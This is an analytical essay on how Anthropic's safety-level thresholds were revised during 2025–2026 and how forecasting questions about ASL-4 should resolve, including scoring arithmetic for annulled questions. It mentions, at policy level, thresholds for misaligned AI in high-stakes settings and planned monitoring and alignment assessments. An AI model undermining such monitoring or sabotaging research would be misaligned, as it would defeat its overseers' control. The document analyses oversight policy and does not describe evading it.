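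The background text of question 38590 quotes all three but dates them to October 2024, though Anthropic published them in March 2025. A resolver who judged the question by the October 2024 text, as the background suggests, would not find CBRN-4 in it.

AI R&D-4 fits the list poorly because it called only for ASL-3 safeguards, along with a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. According to the question's background, it might not require ASL-4 protections on its own. People close to the policy used the ASL-4 label for it anyway. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, referred to Anthropic's "ASL-4 Autonomy threshold" in its review of the company's 2025 pilot risk report. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) includes an Anthropic statement that mentions "our AI Safety Level 4 threshold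 for autonomous AI R&D".

This loose usage could have determined how the question resolved. If Anthropic had found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, many readers would have concluded that the company had reached ASL-4, although that threshold required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed it, and two weeks later removed the threshold from its policy.

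### The dispute over the 2023 promise

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post by a freelance journalist, accused the company of releasing a model it considered risky without meeting one of its own requirements.

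Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. It committed instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The journalist later updated the post with a further response from Anthropic and a clarification that the company had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy. The criticism of how Anthropic announced the change is still partly fair. On its public page of updates, Anthropic lists three changes for March 2025, including the new commitment, but does not mention the promise it replaced.

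By the time it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had done part of what it promised. It had thresholds above those for ASL-3 and had run tests it described as ASL-4 evaluations. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, one expert probed the model for help with novel weapons and judged that it would not assist specialists to a substantially concerning degree. On some computational biology tasks, however, Anthropic's models scored above the cutoffs for ruling out ASL-4, partly because the answers had leaked into their training data. Anthropic acknowledged that it was difficult to say what level of ability would warrant ASL-4 safeguards.

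The company therefore had tests for ASL-4 but no settled standard for judging the results, and it had not defined the safeguards. The critics were right that it abandoned the promise instead of fulfilling it. For forecasters, this meant that Anthropic would have to finish defining ASL-4 before anyone could reach it.

### What the rewrite left of the levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists four thresholds: helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons, helping capable groups make novel ones, having the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, and automating research in key fields. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious recommendation for all developers, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

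Anthropic does not list ASL-4 among the safeguards for any of the four. For novel weapons, it promised protections "at least as strong as" its ASL-3 protections for known weapons, applied to a wider range of uses. A model could therefore cross the threshold that replaced CBRN-4 and still have safeguards that Anthropic describes by reference to ASL-3.

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it still uses ASLs to distinguish between "present levels of risk mitigations", meaning those it maintains for existing models. It no longer uses them for future levels because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument must cover. Anthropic could still call some future set of working safeguards ASL-4, but the policy does not require it to, and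 no threshold triggers that label.

Anthropic's documents do not always follow this distinction. Its February 2026 Risk Report has separate headings for "ASL-2 models" and "ASL-3 models", which is the older, colloquial usage. A forecaster who searches the new policy for "ASL-4" is also likely to find "SL4", a level on the research organisation RAND's separate scale for protecting model weights. Anthropic mentions SL4 as roughly the security that the industry should have against strong attackers. Meeting it would not mean that Anthropic had reached ASL-4.

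When Anthropic released version 3.0, it gave reasons for the rewrite that bear directly on the ASL-4 questions. It had found preset levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, because more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

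So Anthropic considered writing the definition that forecasters were waiting for and decided against it. This doesn't look like an oversight that a later version will correct, and a literal "ASL-4" seems unlikely.

GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The forecasting questions already had this last weakness, because they all depend on Anthropic's announcements.

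The new reports did help forecasters by giving resolvers regular documents to check. Anthropic committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to discuss in each one whether it believes it has crossed the policy's thresholds. If it finds that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic may redact parts of these documents, but since version 3.4 it must disclose each redaction.

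### From CBRN-4 to CB-2

Anthropic's system cards now call the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and closely matches the old CBRN-3. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and is the nearest successor to CBRN-4, but its definition has changed twice.

| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological |
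| Who gets help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons | Significantly helps them obtain and deploy weapons | Replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment |
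| Scale of harm | Unstated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the February wording of this threshold. Version 3.3 lowered the scale of harm, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but significant help is no longer enough. The model must now replace expertise that, according to a footnote, only some hundreds of people have. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic explained the change as a way to "better track the threat model of concern".

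Two weeks after the new wording took effect, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. In their system card, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

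That admission comes close to meeting the February definition, under which a model had to "significantly help threat actors" such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. But the definition also required that the resulting weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not say they could. The admission is closer to CBRN-4, which had no minimum scale of harm. A forecaster on question 38589 could reasonably argue that in June 2026 Anthropic had in effect reported CBRN-4 capability without naming the threshold.

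No is still the better answer for that date, because the question requires a report that a system has reached the level, and Anthropic had just reported that the system was below the level's successor. Helping threat actors in general also differs from helping state programmes, which may already employ the specialists a model would replace. Still, the old definition was easier to meet in most respects. A model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist would almost certainly have crossed CBRN-4, while one that only speeds up a programme's existing work might cross CBRN-4 but not CB-2. A finding of CB-2 would therefore justify a Yes on 38589, but repeated findings below CB-2 would not show that a model would have failed the 2025 test.

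Forecasters can't easily predict a CB-2 finding from benchmark scores. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, noted Anthropic's reliance on labour-intensive evaluations by people. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. Anthropic has also kept its later models below the threshold. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, a forecast on a related question, attributes the November 2026 result for Claude Mythos 5.2 to persistent errors of scientific judgement.

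### From an entry-level researcher to a doubling of progress

The thresholds for AI research changed more than those for weapons. AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, has no direct successor. Its requirement for a written case about misalignment moved to the sabotage threshold, which Anthropic later renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". That threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system, so a model can meet it without gaining any new ability. A resolver should not treat it as the new ASL-4, since AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3.

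AI R&D-5 is the closer ancestor of the new threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has worded in three ways.

| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, *or* AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
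| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be at least twice the fastest pace that developers sustained without such help, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration |

Anthropic made the April change because readers could take the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The company meant doubling the rate of AI progress as a whole, which is much harder. In its example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

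A small variation on this example shows the gap that the July change closed. Suppose the fastest sustained pace in the past was ninefold growth a year, and that without AI's help progress would now have slowed to threefold. If AI's help keeps growth at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be (3 × 3 = 9), which is enough to meet the April test of speed. It falls far short under the July text, which would require 81-fold growth. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, not cases in which AI offsets a slowdown, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

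Another change in the April text matters more for the forecasting questions. In February, the test was what "a model" could do. Since April, the second route has required only that Anthropic "observe or expect" faster progress overall, so Anthropic can find that the threshold is met without naming a model. The 2025 questions, however, were about when "an AI system" would reach a level.

Anthropic's judgement on this threshold has also been less certain than its wording suggests. In the system card for Mythos 5, it placed the model well below its human engineers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, opens with a section on the changes to both thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones, and complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections without changing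 its conclusions. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's opinion can't resolve any of these questions, because they depend on what Anthropic reports. But it suggests that Anthropic's report may come some months after its models gained the ability.

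### Question 38590 against the 2026 record

Read literally, question 38590 requires Anthropic to report that it has reached something called ASL-4. Read by intent, it requires Anthropic to report one of the dangers that the question's background associates with ASL-4, whatever the company now calls it. The table applies both readings to three events from 2026 and four that could still happen.

| Event | Literal reading | Reading by intent |
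|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 judged below AI R&D-4, February 2026 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 judged below CB-2 but able to help well-resourced attackers, June 2026 | No | No, though arguable |
| Anthropic finds that the company has met the automated-research threshold, November 2026 | No | Arguable |
| Anthropic reports that a model crosses CB-2 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic treats a model as CB-2 because it cannot rule it out | No | Arguable |
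| Anthropic reports that a model meets the automated-research threshold | No | Yes |
| Anthropic calls its current safeguards "ASL-4" | Yes | Depends on the reason |

The literal column has one Yes, for an event that has little to do with danger. Anthropic could improve its classifiers and security, call the result ASL-4 under the appendix, and resolve the question without finding any new ability in its models. A model could also help a small team build a novel pathogen without resolving the question, because Anthropic plans to respond to that by applying ASL-3 protections more widely.

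Reading the question by its intent is better because its background is almost entirely about capabilities, and the creator of the Manifold copy promised traders that the copy's criteria followed the spirit of the question. For a resolver who reads it this way, the only practical choice is to use the version of the new thresholds in force on the day of the report, since Anthropic does not publish findings against versions that have been replaced.

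The arguable events are the most likely source of dispute. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that finding, which concerns the company's rate of progress, with a system card that places Anthropic's newest model below the same threshold. A precautionary CB-2 designation would raise the same problem as Claude Opus 4, where a level's safeguards were activated without a finding that the model had reached the threshold. The background to question 38590 opens with that episode, so the question's author knew this could happen, but the text does not settle whether such an activation would count for ASL-4.

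Two of the Manifold markets have less room for interpretation. The announcement market closed at the end of 2025, before the rewrite. The other, "By what year will any AI lab release a model under ASL-4 measures?", is now the hardest to resolve because Anthropic never specified the measures. A resolver could substitute the industry-wide recommendations, but Anthropic presents those as goals it cannot promise to meet.

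Question 38589 is easier to adapt to the rewrite than 38590 because it names one capability, which has one recognisable successor. Under Metaculus's rule on obsolete sources, an administrator could replace CBRN-4 with CB-2 without changing what the question is mainly about. CB-2 leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, but this is a small difference because Anthropic's published evaluations have concentrated on biology. An administrator applying the same rule to 38590 would have two successors to consider, CB-2 and automated research, and the earlier finding would decide the date. The administrator could instead annul the question because Anthropic abolished the scale it relied on, but this would discard forecasts about capabilities that Anthropic still tests for and reports on.

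It is unclear whether Metaculus has ruled on either question, and it has little need to hurry, since Question 38589 does not close until January 2036. If administrators kept to the literal wording, the question would stay open until then and resolve as later than the closing date, and forecasters who expected 2027 would score badly because Anthropic changed a name. Metaculus is reluctant to alter open questions because it wants to protect people who have already forecast, but this question had three forecasters in November 2025, so an early clarification would do little harm. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and in it the company must again discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research.

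## Anthropic's company-wide threshold finding of November 2026

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated research and forecasts, has a question that does not depend on Anthropic ever using the name ASL-4. It asks whether Anthropic will make a formal public determination "equivalent" to ASL-4 before 21 May 2027. Any of these events counts as Yes:

- Anthropic formally states in public that a model crosses CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
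- Anthropic makes the same kind of statement about Cyber Tier 2, which concerns the ability to carry out novel attacks autonomously.
- Anthropic makes the same kind of statement about automated AI research.
- Anthropic activates "equivalent next-tier safeguards".

FutureSearch puts the chance of a Yes at 78%. The forecast is undated but probably comes from the second half of November 2026. It discusses an amendment that Anthropic made on 10 November to its filing for an initial public offering, and it calls Anthropic "a newly public company". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company had not yet sold the shares on 17 November. The forecast also doesn't mention the pause on general releases of new advanced models that Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

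### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic changed its account of automated research twice in about two weeks. In its original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and was considering changes to the policy that would preserve human control.

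On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying it made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic added that it had not relied on its observations of current models. The quotation supports FutureSearch's two main points, that the finding rests largely on expected progress and that it concerns the company rather than a named model.

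A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. This is compatible with the filing, because Anthropic was assessing one model in the card and its whole research programme in the filing.

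The company also removed its earlier statement that it had not designated any current model. In the new wording, Anthropic said that current models were not the basis for the finding. That is a better guide for traders than the deletion, which could be read as a hint that some model had crossed the threshold.

### How a rate of research can meet a threshold

The policy has two routes to the automated-research threshold. The first is replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, which employees can check by testing a model. The second is a doubled rate of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible. Because of the word "expect", Anthropic can make the finding before any existing model has shown the doubling.

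Suppose a developer would make 12 months' worth of progress in a year without AI's help, and had never sustained a faster pace until last year, when it made 18 months' worth. The developer forecasts that the models now in training will bring 24 months' worth over the coming year. If it also thinks that automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and that the trend is likely to speed up further, it has already met the threshold, even though its speed-up so far is only 1.5 times and no model it has built could replace its research staff.

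Anthropic measures the fastest past pace over at least three model generations, but it does not name a metric for "AI aggregate capabilities", and different metrics can give different rates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company whose gains came mostly from that stage could speed up greatly without its loss curve showing it.

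The estimates were close to the threshold before November. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) later reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of this to AI. The estimate does not confirm the threshold finding, because Anthropic's threshold covers capabilities as a whole and compares progress with a world in which AI contributes little to research. AI was already helping Anthropic's staff a year earlier, so a doubling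 since then could mean more than a doubling over the threshold's baseline. It could also mean less, if extra computing power or staff explains a large part of the gain.

Outsiders can't check the forecasts on which the November finding depends. METR had about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic didn't tell investors how much acceleration it expects, when it expects it, or which models it had in mind. Someone resolving a forecasting question can therefore confirm that Anthropic made the finding but can't determine whether it was right.

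### Does the filing settle the question?

The argument for Yes begins with the question's title, which asks whether *Anthropic* will make a determination and does not mention a model. Anthropic told a securities regulator that it had "made a determination" about a threshold on FutureSearch's list. That statement was formal and public, although Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's definition also supports Yes, because the threshold describes what AI systems can do, and a doubled rate of progress is one of the company's two official ways of recognising that ability. Requiring a single model to cross the threshold by itself would rule out that way.

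On the other side, FutureSearch's criteria call for a statement that "a model crosses" a threshold, and on 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model had not. Anthropic has a usual wording for such findings. It wrote in the Claude Opus 5 system card, for example, that the model "does not cross" the automated-research threshold, and it could have used the same wording for a model that did.

Anthropic's policy also distinguishes between a model that exists and one that the company expects. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the automated-research threshold. One of its commitments about competitors applies when it has developed such a model "or will imminently develop" one. The November finding is based on a model that Anthropic expects.

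Based on the filing alone, No is the better answer, which is also FutureSearch's view. But one of FutureSearch's reasons, that Anthropic named no specific model, is weak. The criteria don't require a name, and the contents of Anthropic's August Risk Report list one model only as "Model 2". A statement that Model 2 had crossed the threshold would have been enough. The November finding falls short because Anthropic did not claim that any existing model, named or unnamed, had crossed it.

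FutureSearch notes that Anthropic increasingly assesses automated research for the company as a whole. If it continues to do so, then under this reading its research could keep accelerating until May 2027, and Anthropic could say so publicly, without this part of the question resolving Yes.

Forecasters can look for whether Anthropic applies the "highly capable" label to any model in its next Risk Report. Anthropic will have to decide this because its policy requires a full review by at least one outside body when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has heavily redacted it. Applying the label would provide the statement about a model that the question requires. Commissioning a review would not be enough, because the policy also allows reviews for other reasons.

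### Two documents and the word "equivalent"

The thresholds in the question come from two Anthropic documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic keeps the second separate because laws such as California's SB 53 have their own definitions of catastrophic risk.

| Threshold in the question | Where it comes from | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
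| CB-2 | Responsible Scaling Policy, under the heading "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" | Mythos 5.2 below it |
| Automated AI research | Responsible Scaling Policy, under the heading "Automated R&D in key domains" | Met by the company, not by Mythos 5.2 |
| Cyber Tier 2 | Frontier Compliance Framework | Mythos 5.2 in the tier below |

None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. FutureSearch left the threshold for misaligned AI systems off its list. A finding on that threshold should not count, because the question lists three thresholds with no sign that they are only examples.

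The label "CB-2" does not appear in the policy's table of thresholds. Anthropic used it in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, where it reported tests under both documents together. A new label alone would therefore do little harm, because a resolver could match the description in the policy. The policy's change log would also help a resolver trace a renamed threshold.

A change to the automated-research threshold is more likely and would be harder to handle. Anthropic writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, and it has told investors that it is considering an update. If it added an "early automation" threshold in January 2027 and reported in March that a model had crossed it, someone holding Yes could call this the next tier above the present one. But the question names the existing threshold, and crossing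 an easier one is not equivalent, so the answer should be No unless the new threshold is about as demanding as the old.

Cyber Tier 2 is vulnerable to revision in a different way. Anthropic may rewrite its compliance framework because a law changes, and the Responsible Scaling Policy's log need not record that, so a resolver who followed only the policy could miss the change. If Anthropic later added a cyber threshold to the policy under another name, the resolver would have to compare the two texts to decide whether it was the same tier.

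In the criteria, however, FutureSearch attaches "equivalent" to the safeguards, and there it has very little to refer to. Anthropic never specified safeguards for ASL-4, and for CB-2 it plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. For automated research it plans a set of projects:

- ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI-development activity, which AI systems search for threats
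- systematic assessments of Claude's alignment
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do

Staff will finish these projects gradually, and some may have no clear end. Anthropic could announce the activation of ASL-3 on a particular day because it had a defined package of measures. There is no comparable package here, so a resolver would have to decide how many finished projects amount to activation.

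FutureSearch still considers this the most likely route to Yes. It says the projects become mandatory once Anthropic crosses the threshold, and cites target dates of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring and 15 January for a framework on the pace of AI development. "Mandatory" is too strong, since Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmap "not hard commitments". If Anthropic set the January dates before its November finding, meeting them would show that it was keeping to a schedule rather than responding to the threshold. FutureSearch concedes that Anthropic might describe new measures as ordinary policy updates.

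The pause on releases doesn't fill the gap. Although it is a safety measure in the ordinary sense, it is not among the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold, and the policy allows for pauses in other circumstances. The pause may even lower the chance of a Yes, because with fewer general releases Anthropic would probably publish fewer system cards in which it might report that a model had crossed CB-2 or Cyber Tier 2.

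FutureSearch is the only source for some of the inputs to the 78%, namely the two January dates and Mythos 5.2's results on CB-2 and cyberattacks. The CB-2 result is the least doubtful of these, because Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below the same threshold, though "with some uncertainty".

Assume a 30% chance that Anthropic reports a model over one of the three thresholds in time, and that the safeguards route is independent of this. The safeguards route then needs a chance of about 69% for the overall forecast to reach 78% (1 − 0.70 × 0.31 ≈ 0.78). At 50%, the total falls to 65%. The two routes are probably positively correlated, since a model that crossed a threshold would also give Anthropic a reason to announce safeguards, and that would lower the total further. With no defined package to activate, 50% is easier to defend than 69%, so 78% looks somewhat high.

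## How a possible revision changes a forecast, and how wording can guard against it

Someone forecasting a question about a safety framework has to consider that it could resolve Yes, resolve No, or be annulled after a revision. Even with a probability for each outcome, the forecaster has to enter a single number, and the best number depends on what happens to the question if the framework drops the category it asks about.

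### The arithmetic of annulment

Annulled questions go unscored on Metaculus, and Metaculus' *Rules for Competitions* extend this to tournaments, so only Yes and No matter to a forecaster. Under the Brier score, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of

P(Yes) × (1 − q)² + P(No) × q²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty is smallest at q = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities gives the same fraction. On Manifold, where an N/A resolution returns the stake, a trader who buys a Yes share at price q gains 1 − q on a Yes and loses q on a No. The trader breaks even on average when q equals that same fraction, ignoring the cost of having mana tied up.

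If a question resolves No when the named source is silent, a dropped category counts as a No, and the best forecast is P(Yes). Under this rule, the resolution can fail to match the event people care about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, which required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the department never confirmed it, so the question resolved No.

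If a Manifold creator would instead settle the market at a percentage r after a drop, a Yes share is worth P(Yes) + P(dropped) × r. If the creator would settle at q, the price just before the drop, then q must equal P(Yes) + P(dropped) × q, which gives the same fraction as annulment. Unlike annulment, this lets traders who had already sold at a profit keep it.

Suppose a category has a 30% chance of being dropped by the developer before any report, and a 40% chance of a High report if the developer keeps it. The outcomes are then 28% Yes (0.7 × 0.4), 42% No (0.7 × 0.6) and 30% dropped. The best forecast is 28/70, or 40%, if the resolver annuls the question when the category is dropped, and 28% if the lack of a report counts as No.

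Now suppose the developer has a 50% chance of dropping the category if the answer would have been Yes and a 20% chance if it would have been No. The probabilities become 20% Yes, 48% No and 32% dropped, and the best forecast under annulment falls to 20/68, or about 29%. The last row of the table reverses the two drop rates.

| Chance of a drop | Yes | No | Dropped | Best forecast if annulled | Best forecast if silence means No | Best price if settled at 50% |
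|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% either way | 28% | 42% | 30% | 40% | 28% | 43% |
| 50% if Yes, 20% if No | 20% | 48% | 32% | 29% | 20% | 36% |
| 20% if Yes, 50% if No | 32% | 30% | 38% | 52% | 32% | 51% |

With annulment, as in the first row, the forecast is 40% however likely the drop is. This holds only if the drop is unrelated to the answer, and there are reasons to expect a link in either direction. Tests and thresholds often stop working just as models approach them, so a revision may remove questions heading for Yes. Anthropic, for example, removed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher two weeks after reporting that this capability was becoming hard to rule out. But a developer may also drop a category because the danger looks remote, which would remove mostly questions heading for No.

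Anyone who uses the forecast as a measure of danger has to work backwards from the price. In the second row, a price of 29% reflects a belief that the model has a 40% chance of reaching the level. A policymaker who read the price as the risk would underestimate it by more than a quarter, even if every trader were rational.

Forecasters often don't know how the resolver will treat a drop. If they think annulment and No are equally likely, half of the dropped 30% in the first row counts toward No, and the best forecast is 28/85, or 33%. The wording of a question can therefore change a good forecast by several percentage points without any new evidence about AI.

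METR's staff once estimated how capable models would be separately from whether the question would resolve clearly. METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. Nikola, a staff member, took a rough poll of colleagues on how long the longest horizon would be at the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported a similar measure. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. They gave around a 60% chance that the question would not end up ambiguous.

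The 68% and 29% are the right forecasts for a question that would be annulled if METR stopped reporting. If the question would resolve No in that case, they would fall to about 41% and 17%. The polls had only 12 and 10 respondents. METR's reporting was in doubt because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours, so very capable models were the most likely cause of a missing number. The chance that some model could handle 32-hour tasks was therefore probably higher than 29%.

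Metaculus collects such estimates separately through conditional pairs. People forecast one question twice, once assuming that another question resolves Yes and once assuming No, and Metaculus annuls the forecast whose assumption turns out false. Pairing "Will OpenAI report High?" with "Will OpenAI drop the category first?" would show how much of a low forecast came from doubts about the model and how much from doubts about the framework.

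### Why the record favours Yes

A question with a deadline can resolve Yes on any day before it, but can resolve No only at the end. If a developer rewrites its framework before the deadline, questions that have already resolved Yes keep that result, while the rewrite voids all the open questions, including every one that would have resolved No.

Suppose there are 100 such questions, each running for a calendar year with a 40% chance of Yes, spread evenly over the months. At the end of June, developers rewrite the frameworks behind half of them. The 50 untouched questions produce 20 Yes and 30 No. The other 50 have produced 10 Yes by the end of June, and resolvers annul the remaining 40. The final record has 30 Yes and 30 No, a Yes rate of 50% instead of 40%.

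A calibration figure compares the probabilities people gave with how often the events happened. Someone who said 40% every time was right about each developer and each model, but looks underconfident because the events in the record happened 50% of the time. A forecaster who had allowed for the rewrites would have entered 50%, which the annulment fraction gives for 30% Yes and 30% No. That forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, but the 50% is not an estimate of how often models reach the level.

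The AI 2025 survey shows the same pattern on a very small scale. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists three scored risk-level questions. All three resolved Yes, and the median forecasts averaged 52%. The annulled persuasion question was heading for No, and counting it as a No would have made the result three Yes out of four, against an average forecast of 49%. The forecasts would still have looked too low, but by less, so leaving out that question explains only part of the gap.

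Questions that ask for a date have the same problem, because a revision removes the cases where the event would have come late. This makes forecasters who always expect things soon look better than they should. Questions with a series of thresholds can have the problem too. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has options from more than 6 hours to more than 50, and its creator allows an option to resolve early if a model passes it early. If METR had stopped reporting in the summer and the creator had annulled the unresolved options, only Yes answers would have been left.

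Analysts can reduce the bias by publishing a second figure that counts every annulled question as No. In the example, that figure is 30%, so the true 40% lies between the two figures. This works if framework rewrites are unrelated to what models can do. Question writers can also replace a one-year question with four quarterly ones. A rewrite in June then leaves the first quarter's No answers in the record.

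### What question writers have done since

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026 that appears to have dropped the framework questions. Lifland announced that the survey covered benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, but did not explain why it no longer covered risk levels. Cotra, who had forecast all four risk-level questions the year before, published measurable forecasts for 2026 on a time horizon, a capabilities index, revenue and two measures of public opinion. The survey question closest to a framework is about a test of research and engineering bottlenecks whose scores OpenAI reports.

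The organisers did plan for sources that change. The copies of the questions on Manifold contain these rules:

| Question | If the source changes | If the source disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* | Use the latest official version | Ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no 2026 results |
| Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* | Use the most recent official scores; if their meaning changes, the resolver may adjust them or call the question ambiguous | No rule |
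| Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* | Use a new set of tasks if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" | No rule |
| Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* | Accept either of two wordings, or another the resolver judges comparable | Ambiguous if there is no comparable poll in the last six months of 2026 |

All four name Lifland as the person with final judgement. This is a clear improvement on 2025, when the organisers had to invent a policy after OpenAI's rewrite, but one gap remains. On the doubling-time market, a trader asked whether an ambiguous result would cancel every option, or whether the creator would rule out the impossible ones and split the payout among the rest. Another replied that the formula would still give an answer if METR never published again, because it would use the record-setting models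 already measured. That does not help if METR changes its tasks and people disagree about whether the new ones are comparable.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Lifland will probably have to decide whether those tasks are a clear successor to the old ones. A separate Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, followed METR's headline figure, with notice that it might resolve N/A if METR stopped publishing one and its later tests were too different to compare.

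*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark for how often forecasting questions have to be annulled. It describes a system built at FutureSearch in which AI agents research, write and check questions. In the autumn of 2025 the system wrote 14,073 questions and kept the 1,499 that passed its checks, all due to resolve by the end of that year. An expert resolved a random 100 of these by hand and found that 3 should have been annulled, from which the researchers estimate a rate of 3.9% for the whole set. They put the historical rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

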